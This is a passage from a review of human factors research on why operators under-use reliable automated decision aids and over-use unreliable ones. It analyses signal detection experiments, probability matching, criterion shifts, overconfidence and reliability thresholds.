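Bartlett also tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable in the same task. People performed better with the two more reliable aids than with the 60% one, but fell further short of the best possible performance as reliability rose. The next table helps to explain why by showing the accuracy that an operator who is right 84% of the time alone would reach with each aid, if both answers are equally common and the operator's and the aid's errors are independent.

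| What the operator does | With a 60% aid | With an 85% aid | With a 96% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Uses probability matching | 69.7% | 84.9% | 95.5% |
| Shifts the criterion half as far as is best | 84.5% | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Shifts the criterion by the best amount | 84.6% | 90.7% | 96.6% |

Ignoring the 60% aid loses only half a percentage point, while ignoring the 96% aid loses more than 12. Someone who ignored all three aids would therefore look almost perfectly efficient with the worst and very inefficient with the best. The pattern Bartlett found shows that under-use does more harm when an aid is good, not that people become less sensible as aids improve.

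Operators also fall further short of the best possible accuracy when the task is harder. *Leaving money on the table* varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 participants, and found the largest shortfalls with the most reliable aid and in the hardest task. The researchers attribute this to people failing to depend on the aid more when it is better or when they need it more. If an operator with a 93% reliable aid shifted the criterion as far as the average participant in the dot experiments, one who is right 84% of the time alone would finish less than three points below the best possible accuracy. One who is right 69% of the time alone would finish ten points below it, because weaker evidence requires a much larger shift. The published abstract doesn't mention telling participants the aid's reliability, so the experiment is evidence about under-use in general, not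 specifically about people who know the figure.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* also varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses with help from an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. Each aid had its own avatar, and students got feedback after every trial. The main description of the procedure doesn't mention telling students the percentages, so they apparently had to learn how reliable each aid was.

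In the first experiment, where each aid had a separate session, the 82% aid raised accuracy on difficult shapes by only about one percentage point over working alone, which could have been chance. In the second, which mixed the aids at random, it clearly helped with difficult shapes but not with easy ones. The first result probably understates how much people used the aid. The researchers excluded four of the 36 students because they were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong. Those students may have been inattentive, as the researchers thought, or they may have been the ones who followed the aid most.

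More realistic tasks have given similar results. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* used a 93% reliable aid, and performance was closest to that of someone who settles every disagreement with the aid by flipping a coin. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* also describes an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which an aid reduced some of the harm from time pressure, but people using it still did worse than the aid alone.

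### Which causes could a figure remove?

The proposed explanations make different predictions about what should happen when operators hear an accurate figure:

| Why operators might under-use a reliable aid | Should a stated figure help? |
|---|---|
| They think it is less reliable than it is | Yes, if they believe the figure |
| They expect perfection, so each error is a shock | Yes, because it prepares them for errors |
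| They match their use to its reliability | No, because matching starts from the figure |
| They shift their response criterion too little | Only if a low opinion of the aid is the cause |
| They overrate their own judgement | No, because the figure describes only the aid |
| They remember errors they would not have made | Probably not, because it doesn't explain those errors |
| They want to stay involved | No |

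### Probability matching

Participants in the dot experiments went along with the aid far less than matchers would have, although their sensitivity was closest to what matching would produce. Bartlett and McCarley looked at both sensitivity and how participants' answers depended on the aid's, because people can reach the same sensitivity in different ways.

An operator who, working alone, is right 84% of the time would disagree with an aid that is right 93% of the time on about 20 trials in 100. A matcher, who overrules the aid at random, would do so on only one or two of those trials, and an ideal operator on three or four. The response criteria that Bartlett and McCarley estimated imply that participants overruled the aid on about ten. They chose when to overrule it better than a matcher would, but did so far too often.

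Bartlett's later study is further evidence against matching. Someone who followed a 60% aid in 60% of disagreements would drop from 84% accuracy to 70%. Matchers should therefore have fallen furthest short of the best possible performance with this aid, but participants came closest to it.

Matching has better support when operators cannot see the evidence for themselves. Bartlett and McCarley cite two experiments of this kind, by Bliss and colleagues (1995) and Wiegmann (2002). Schuler's meta-analysis also looks consistent with matching. For every ten-point increase in the share of alerts that were true, the share that operators followed unchecked rose by about seven points. For silences it rose by about nine. Perfect matching would give ten in both cases.

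However, these averages may again hide individuals who always or never follow the aid. Schuler and Yang had 41 people steer and look for threats with an aid's help. Compliance, reliance and scores all rose with experience, and many participants ended up using a single extreme strategy. Some operators may therefore match at first and stop once they know the task.

In any case, matching would lower accuracy only slightly with a highly reliable aid. In the earlier table, an operator who matches with the 96% aid is only about one percentage point below the best possible accuracy.

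### Too small a shift

Participants in the dot experiments shifted their response criterion in the right direction, but not far enough. The average shifts were 0.54 and 0.60, while the best shift was 1.19 in each direction. They used an aid that was right 93% of the time roughly as an ideal operator would use one that was right 78% of the time.

People adjust too little in other detection tasks as well. Bartlett and McCarley relate their result to "sluggish beta", the tendency to change one's criterion too little when targets become more common or the payoffs change. If the same habit causes operators to under-use aids, the under-use has little to do with attitudes to machines. *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes the leading account of aided decisions as "sluggish", meaning that operators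 shift the right way but not far enough.

The data fit another account equally well, in which an operator who disagrees with the aid defers to it a fixed share of the time, however strong their own evidence is. Bartlett and McCarley scored both accounts on a scale where lower is better and a difference of three to seven is considerable evidence for the lower-scoring account. Deferring scored 2,374 and shifting scored 2,375.

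They prefer the shift because the other account fits only if people's rates of deferring to the aid are spread evenly from never to always, which they think is unlikely. But Schuler's uninformed students in the drone task varied almost that much, even after 75 trials with the same detector. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that Kneeland and colleagues also found that people tended to use the aid on some trials and the raw evidence on others instead of combining them.

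The average shift does not seem to explain the whole shortfall either. An operator who was right 84% of the time alone and shifted by the average amounts should reach about 92%, but participants reached about 90%. Some of them probably shifted much less than average or shifted inconsistently.

A small shift is also more a description of under-use than an explanation of it. Operators may shift too little because they doubt the aid, trust themselves too much, or are slow to adjust to anything. A stated figure would help most with doubt about the aid. Even then it might not be enough, since the maritime participants who were told their aid was 90% reliable began with an average estimate of about 80%.

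### Confidence in one's own judgement

An operator can believe that an aid is 93% reliable and still reject its advice because they think they are just as good. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* summarises several studies in which self-confidence predicted use. Kantowitz and colleagues found that drivers tended to disregard traffic information when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the system, particularly in familiar places. De Vries and colleagues found that the difference between trust and self-confidence strongly predicted whether people planned a route themselves or left it to the system, and that people were generally biased towards trusting themselves.

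How hard operators think a task is may affect their use of an aid more than how hard it really is. In a visual search experiment by Schwark and colleagues, participants used the aid more when the task was labelled "difficult", whatever its actual difficulty. Operators who aren't told that a task is hard may not realise how much they need help.

Overconfidence alone probably doesn't explain the dot experiments, though. To justify shifting only about half as far as they should, participants who fully believed the 93% figure would have had to think they were right about 98% of the time without the aid. They were right 84% of the time, and had feedback on every trial to correct them. It is more plausible that they somewhat overestimated their own accuracy and also underestimated the aid's. Someone who put their own accuracy at 90% and the aid's in the low 80s would shift by about the same amount.

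If overconfidence is part of the cause, operators need to know their own accuracy as well as the aid's. Yin and colleagues found that people agreed with a model more after learning both scores, even when the model's score was lower than its stated accuracy. Bartlett and McCarley's participants saw "Correct!" or "Incorrect!" after each answer and, in the third experiment, a running total of points. They would have had to work out for themselves that the aid was nine percentage points more accurate than they were.

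McCarley, in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, found that teams of a person and an aid were less efficient than pairs of people. General overconfidence or an inability to combine two opinions could also affect pairs of people, so neither seems to fully explain why operators under-use aids. The difference need not come from a prejudice against machines, however, because two people can usually discuss how sure they are.

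### The expectation of perfection

People often expect a machine to be flawless, so they judge its first mistakes especially harshly. The best-known evidence is from *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). In three studies, students judged whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, contained a camouflaged soldier. At first, they considered the automated aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had heard why the aid might make mistakes.

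Operators under-use aids even when told to expect errors, so surprise at those errors probably isn't the whole explanation. The instructions in the dot experiments explained that "93% reliable" also means "expect seven errors in 100", and participants still under-used the aid. Barg-Walkow and Rogers told one group the correct figure, 75%. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, this group also underestimated the aid, although nobody had led them to expect perfection.

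Operators might give errors too much weight even when they expect them. Under the delta rule described earlier, the learning rate would have to be nearly four times as high after an error as after a success for an operator's estimate of a 93% reliable aid to settle at 78%. The three-to-one ratio that Yang and colleagues found for trust gives little support for such a large difference in learning rates, since equal rates would produce about the same ratio.

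Knowing why an aid fails helps operators judge what an error implies about its performance elsewhere. If they know that the aid can mistake shadows for soldiers, a false alarm in a shadow is no reason to doubt it in open ground. They can't work this out from a percentage alone. In the study by Dzindolet and colleagues, knowing why the aid might err increased both trust and reliance.

The explanation had this effect even when the trust was unwarranted, so it made people more willing to use the aid without making them better judges of it. That helps only if they were under-using the aid. Giving operators an accurate figure along with the explanation might help them judge whether the aid deserves more use, but the study mainly compared people who had a reason for the errors with people who did not.

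A description of how an aid works can also increase use. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions at sea. Participants who learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid used complied with it more and performed better. Like the explanation of errors, this information gave them a reason for the advice, which a reliability figure does not provide.

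### Errors the operator would not have made

Operators notice an aid's mistake most when the right answer is obvious to them. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research by Madhavan and colleagues showing that failures on tasks people find easy are especially damaging to trust and reliance.

This could make a very good aid look worse than the person using it. In 100 trials of the dot task, a 93% reliable aid makes about seven errors, and an operator who is right 84% of the time alone would have avoided about six of them. The aid would also correct about 15 of the operator's own errors. An operator who kept count would see that the aid was well worth following, but the six cases are probably easier to remember. In those cases, the operator may have been sure of the answer when the aid got it wrong. In many of the 15, the operator was probably unsure and would not credit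 the aid with preventing an error.

A stated reliability figure includes the cases where the aid is right and the operator would have been wrong, but it does not draw attention to them. An operator might learn more from a comparison such as "in the last 100 cases, the aid corrected 15 of your mistakes and you would have corrected 6 of its mistakes". Having operators answer before they see the aid's advice could provide these numbers, although the extra step would take time.

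Some distrust after an obvious error is sensible, because an aid that misses an easy target may have a fault that affects other cases. But the errors of Bartlett and McCarley's aid were unrelated to the image, so a mistake on an easy image was no more reason for distrust than a mistake on a hard one.

### Wanting to do the task oneself

Following a good aid can leave an operator with little to do. In the dot task, the aid's answer came before the image, so a participant who always followed it could have responded without looking. The instructions also reminded participants that they could disagree with the aid at any time and ended, "Use your own best judgement." Some participants may have taken this as a request to judge the images themselves, and thought that copying the aid would defeat the purpose of the experiment.

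Cornelius (2025), in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, uses the term "intent error" for knowingly choosing an option that is less likely to succeed. Operators who understand that the aid is better but prefer to do the work themselves make this error, and a more accurate figure will not change their minds. Boredom may have a similar effect when there is a second task. Some of the students in Du and colleagues' study checked the photographs because they found steering dull.

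If people reject the aid because they enjoy doing the task themselves, giving them a reason to score well should reduce under-use. Bartlett and McCarley's third experiment awarded five points for each correct answer and deducted five for each wrong one, but participants used the aid about as inefficiently as before. However, the points had little value, since everyone received ten Australian dollars for taking part. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

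Higher stakes may make people more determined to decide for themselves. In the experiment by Schwark and colleagues, participants relied more on their own abilities when a task labelled difficult also carried a higher reward. Similarly, an operator may feel that an important decision is too serious to leave to a machine, although that is when under-using a more accurate aid does the most harm.

### When is it reasonable to reject a reliable aid?

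An operator who often rejects a reliable aid may be right to do so. When targets are rare, most of a very accurate aid's alerts can be false, as they are with the airport scanner. An operator who knows only the 93% figure but suspects that targets are rare therefore has good reason to check when the aid gives an alert, but not when it gives none.

This cannot justify the participants' under-use of the aid in the dot experiments. Neither colour was a rare target, and participants resisted the aid about equally whichever colour it chose.

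Overruling an aid that is probably right can also be justified when one kind of error is worse than the other. If half of all cases are targets and the 93% aid stays silent, there is still a 7% chance that a target is present. An operator with no other evidence should then act as if there is one whenever a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a needless response. An observer who counts only correct answers would see this as severe under-use. Participants in the third dot experiment lost the same number of points for a miss as for a needless response, so this defence does not apply to them either.

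It is also reasonable for operators to doubt the source of a figure at first, but experience should settle much of that doubt if feedback is good. If an operator kept an exact tally of a 93% reliable aid's correct answers over 50 practice trials, the resulting estimate would have a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. An aid that was really 78% reliable would very rarely score as high as 93% over that many trials. Participants in the dot experiments had that much practice before the trials that counted. Operators who get little feedback can reasonably stay sceptical for longer.

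Finally, checking may take so little time and effort that it makes sense even with an excellent aid. If a check always reveals the truth and both kinds of error are equally serious, checking an answer that has a 93% chance of being right is worthwhile as long as the burden of checking is less than 7% of the harm an error would do. A baggage screener who can open a bag in a few seconds may be right to open every bag that sets off the alarm. In the dot task, by contrast, looking at the image took almost no effort but did not reveal the truth, and participants gave too much weight to what they saw.

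## Why do operators over-use unreliable aids even when told the figure?

Over-use is harder to demonstrate than under-use, because operators should give even a poor aid a little weight. An operator who is right 84% of the time alone does slightly better by considering an aid that is 60% reliable than by ignoring it, but should defer to it in only about one in nine disagreements. An operator who deferred to the aid in half of all disagreements would be right only 72% of the time.

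### An aid that answers first

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports over-use among students who knew how reliable their aid was. The students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 slides of Fort Sill, each shown for three-quarters of a second. A "contrast detector" then displayed "present" or "absent", and the students gave their own answer. The detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and students were told the figure early on. They were also told that misses and false alarms were equally serious.

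The students' error rate was 27% when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues count the first kind of error as over-use and the second as under-use, and conclude that over-use was more common at every level of reliability.

That conclusion does not follow, because anyone who gives an aid any weight will make more errors when it is wrong. Take an operator who is right 80% of the time alone and whose errors are unrelated to the aid's. Using a 60% aid as well as possible, this operator would be wrong on 27% of the slides where the aid was wrong and 14% of those where it was right. With a 90% aid, the figures would be 68% and 2%. So the students' results, which pool all three groups, look like nearly ideal use of the 60% aid and serious under-use of the 90% one.

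The close match with the 60% aid is partly luck, since Dzindolet and colleagues derived their error rates from a signal detection measure and do not give the students' accuracy without the aid. But they also infer that the aid's reliability did not affect how much students relied on it. If so, the students' main failing was to treat three very different aids alike. They suggest that reliability might have mattered more if students had received information about it throughout the task.

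In related experiments, participants saw the detector's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would determine how many cafeteria coupons they earned on ten random trials. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81% still chose their own answers. The researchers conclude that people over-use an aid that answers before them and under-use one that answers after them. This comparison is weak because it measures over-use through many small judgements about slides, but under-use through a single choice about whose answers would earn the coupons.

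### Following alarms that are mostly false

Over-use is easier to identify when operators cannot see the evidence behind an alarm, because they should then follow every alarm or none. Bliss and colleagues (1995) tested alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. According to Manzey and colleagues, only about 10% of participants responded to all the alarms or none, while most followed more alarms when more of them were true. Participants also tended to follow a somewhat larger share of alarms than the share that were true.

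Manzey and colleagues extended the range of alarm reliability to 10% and 90% in four experiments with 256 people. In the only experiment where participants could not check the alarms, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic as a second task. An alarm system judged the quality of each container of product, and the students could send the container for rework or let it pass. The system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones in every group. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group.

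These students were unusually well informed about the system's errors. They practised on 100 containers with feedback, then estimated how often the system made each kind of error. Their estimates were close, with slight deviations at the extremes, and they were then shown a table of the true numbers. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so students whose alarms were mostly false should have ignored every alarm.

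By the second block of 100 containers, 16 of the 35 students in the three groups whose alarms were true at most half the time ignored more than 90% of alarms. Another 16 followed some and ignored others, and three followed nearly all. The table shows how often the students with mixed strategies followed alarms, and how accurate someone would be if they followed the same share at random. Each row covers only a few students.

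| Alarms that are true | Share followed by students with mixed strategies | Resulting accuracy on alarms | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 74% | 90% |
| 30% | 47% | 51% | 70% |
| 50% | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 64% | 70% |

Eleven students in the 10% and 30% groups, including the two who followed nearly every alarm, knew the figures but still over-used the aid by following alarms they should have ignored. In the 10% group, about 42 of every 100 containers set off the alarm, and only about four of those were faulty. A student who followed every alarm would lose nearly 70 points per block, while one who ignored every alarm would gain nearly 70.

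Students also relied too much on the system's silences. When 90% of alarms were true, so many containers were faulty that only 41% of silences were correct, and the best policy was to rework every container. Only two students in that group reworked the container after nearly every silence. The others usually or sometimes let containers pass when the system was silent.

In the second experiment, students could check each container against raw data, which took time from the other task. They ignored far fewer alarms, and this was still true in the third experiment, where checking took more effort. Schuler reports that students went back to ignoring alarms in the fourth experiment, which added another task.

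### Following and checking across studies

Schuler combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once, and found the rise in unchecked use described in the previous section, with slopes of 0.74 for alerts and 0.89 for silences. For each percentage-point increase in the aid's predictive value, checking fell by 0.52 percentage points for alerts and 0.90 for silences, but the alert figure comes from only three articles and the silence figure from only two.

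People were equally likely to follow the aid or check it when about 70% of its alerts, or about 60% of its silences, were correct. Schuler takes this as a sign that people check appropriately, because these figures are close to an influential estimate that aids start to help at 70% reliability. The match may well be a coincidence, because how reliable an aid should be before people follow it without checking depends on how long a check takes and how serious an error is, and both varied between studies.

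Slopes below 1 also do not mean that people respond too weakly to the predictive value. An ideal operator switches abruptly at some threshold, so if thresholds differed between studies, the pooled data would show a gentle slope even if every operator were ideal.

### Does an aid below 70% do more harm than good?

The 70% estimate comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. They collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. Everyone could see the raw evidence and had either experienced the aid's errors or heard that it made some. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. They gave a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study tested several levels of reliability. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores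 to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

Scores based on statistical significance depend partly on sample size, so a trivial harm can score −1 in a large study. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis using effect sizes instead in *Separation Management* (2012), a US Federal Aviation Administration technical note. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which Wickens and Dixon had also included. The crossing point was 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only 24% of the variation.

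Aids with nearly the same reliability had opposite effects in different tasks. An aid that was 67% reliable greatly improved performance in an artificial visual search, while one that was 64% reliable made people worse at flying a simulated drone. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Rein and colleagues note that without those two studies, it would be impossible to estimate any crossing point between harm and benefit.

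The reliability figure also depends on what counts as a correct output. Rein and colleagues examined whether software that warns air traffic controllers of converging aircraft was good enough to display more widely. Its reliability was as high as 96% when they gave it credit for staying silent about every pair of aircraft that came within 25 miles horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically of each other, but at most 19% when they gave it no credit for silences. The same software can therefore fall well above or well below the 70% line, depending on how silences are counted.

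A fixed reliability threshold would be surprising in theory too, because the harm from deferring to an aid depends on how accurate the operator is alone. Experts can therefore lose more accuracy by deferring, and Rein and colleagues warn that even an aid that is 80% or 90% reliable might harm experienced controllers.

Monfort (2017) tested the threshold directly in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* and found "very little consistency". The threshold shifted with the kind of error the aid made, the distance of the targets, whether people had to find or identify vehicles, and the performance measure used.

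A follow-up study, *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018), shows how much the kind of error matters. 140 people clicked on tanks in pictures of grassland, where icons marked likely tanks. The marking was 25% to 100% reliable. For half of the participants, the system left some tanks unmarked, and for the rest it marked every tank but also some houses.

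When tanks were left unmarked, participants searched for longer, so they were never less accurate than they were without any icons, even at 25% reliability. Marked houses made them less accurate even when there were only a few. As the number of marked houses grew, participants spent less time on each picture, clicked on more houses and missed more tanks. Over-use alone doesn't explain the missed tanks, since clicking on everything with an icon would have caught every tank. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the clutter led people to stop searching carefully. They told participants that some systems were better than others but gave no figures, so the experiment cannot show whether a figure would have helped.

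In a more recent experiment, reported in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) told 18 students that an aid for finding weapons in baggage was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. With simple "Danger" and "Safe" messages, the students' sensitivity exceeded the aid's own by about 70% with the 70% aid, 41% with the 80% aid and 11% with the 90% aid. So people who knew that their aid was poor did not just defer to it. Even an operator with a d′ of 1.5 who combined graded judgements optimally would gain less over the better aids (about 74%, 34% and 16%), so the shrinking gain does not mean that people used those aids less well. But each group had only six students, and nobody worked without the aid, so the experiment can't show whether the 70% aid helped or harmed its users.

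### Why follow a poor aid?

Following an aid can save effort. Dzindolet and colleagues draw on the idea of "automation bias", in which people use an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing up information themselves. Saving effort explains over-use of an aid's silences better than over-use of its alarms. Students who let containers pass after unreliable silences were taking the easier option, but following alarms that were 90% false took extra clicks and left less time for arithmetic. Students also ignored more alarms when a further task made them busier.

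Seeing an aid's answer can also lead operators to search less for their own, even when they have nothing else to attend to. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had no such plan. An accurate reliability figure might not prevent this, because a pilot who knows that one plan in four is bad still has to think of a better one.

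Operators may also over-use an aid because a figure such as 60% makes it sound more useful than it is. When there are two possible answers, guessing is right half the time, so a 60% aid is only ten points better than chance. When there are six, as in the maritime task, guessing is right 17% of the time, so a 60% aid could be very valuable. In the speed-dating experiments, people who were told that a model was 60% accurate used it about as much as people who were told nothing, so the low figure does not seem to have put them off. But Bartlett's participants, who judged dots with a 60% aid, came close to the best possible performance. People may avoid over-using a weak aid when their own evidence is good.

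Some apparent over-use is correct. By the cost rule described earlier, an operator should follow an alarm that is true only 10% of the time if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a needless response. Real alarms usually guard against serious events, and people may bring the habit of responding to them into the laboratory. That would be an understandable mistake in the chemical plant, where a miss and a needless response each lost two points. Manzey and colleagues similarly suspect that some students were reluctant to ignore alarms outright and settled on a compromise. Experimenters could test this by varying the penalty for a miss. If students already treat misses as very serious, raising the real penalty should have little effect on their behaviour.

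People may also follow alarms because they have no way to check them. Schuler describes a review by Bliss (2003) of seven studies, in which people who could not verify alarms were much more likely to follow all of them. Manzey and colleagues report that extreme responding in that review was up to 52% without a way to check and at most 12% with one. However, the alarms were true at least half the time, so following all of them was often the best policy. Being unable to check pushes people towards following all alarms or none, but it doesn't explain why they would follow alarms that are mostly false.

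Another cause is that operators treat the computer as an expert and so believe it is more accurate than it is. Stating the figure should help most with this cause. Overestimating the aid's accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the students in the chemical plant study had estimated the system's errors quite accurately before they over-used it.

### One cause or two?

If people treat good and bad aids too much alike, they will under-use the good ones and over-use the bad ones, which would explain both the over-use discussed here and the under-use discussed in the previous section. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people with highly reliable aids do worse than they would by depending on them completely, while people whose aids are less than about 75% reliable may keep depending on them when they would do better to ignore them.

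A weak response to the stated figure produces over-use only if people pull that figure towards some middling value. An operator who moves every figure halfway towards 75%, measured in log odds, would treat a 95% aid as 88% reliable, a 60% aid as 68%, and a worthless 50% aid as 63%. An operator who instead shifts the response criterion half as far as they should would treat the same aids as 81%, 55% and 50% reliable, and so would under-use every useful aid and over-use none. The "sluggish" adjustment described in the previous section therefore cannot by itself explain over-use.

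Some evidence suggests that people treat reliability figures as less extreme than they are. The slide experiment found no effect of reliability on how much students relied on the detector, and Meyer and Kuchar's review found that people adjust too little to valid aids and too much to worthless ones. Students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study used advice labelled 60% almost exactly as they should have, but gave far too little weight to advice labelled 90%. The same students saw both labels, so differences between groups cannot explain the contrast.

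Other results show that people are not generally insensitive to reliability. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey that Schuler describes, unchecked acceptance of silences fell by about 25% when their negative predictive value fell from 98% to 93%. It took a drop in positive predictive value from 90% to 70% to reduce unchecked acceptance of alerts by the same amount. People may have reacted so strongly to the five-point drop because they were especially anxious not to miss a fault, which would be a separate cause.

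Averaging across people can also create the pattern when no individual shows it. If each person follows every alarm whose reliability is above a personal threshold and ignores the rest, and thresholds vary, the average rate of following alarms will rise gradually with reliability. Occasional lapses have a similar effect. Someone who means to ignore every unreliable alarm and follow every reliable one, but does the opposite one time in ten, will follow 10% of the unreliable alarms and 90% of the reliable ones. That looks like over-use and under-use, although the person has judged both kinds of alarm correctly.

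To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to give the same people several aids, including one that performs at chance, and state each aid's reliability. They would also need to measure what participants believe about each aid and how accurate they are without one. If a weak response to the stated reliability causes both over-use and under-use, the people who over-use the poor aids most should also under-use the good aids most. If people differ mainly in how willing they are to follow any aid, those who over-use the poor aids should use the good ones well.

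Another test would be to have people answer before they see the aid's answer. This should reduce over-use but leave under-use unchanged or make it worse if the aid's answer replaces people's own search and overconfidence makes them reject good advice. If people instead don't distinguish enough between aids, showing them the figures for a good and a poor aid side by side should reduce both problems. Manzey and colleagues and Dzindolet and colleagues gave each participant an aid of only one reliability, so their results cannot show whether the same people make both mistakes.
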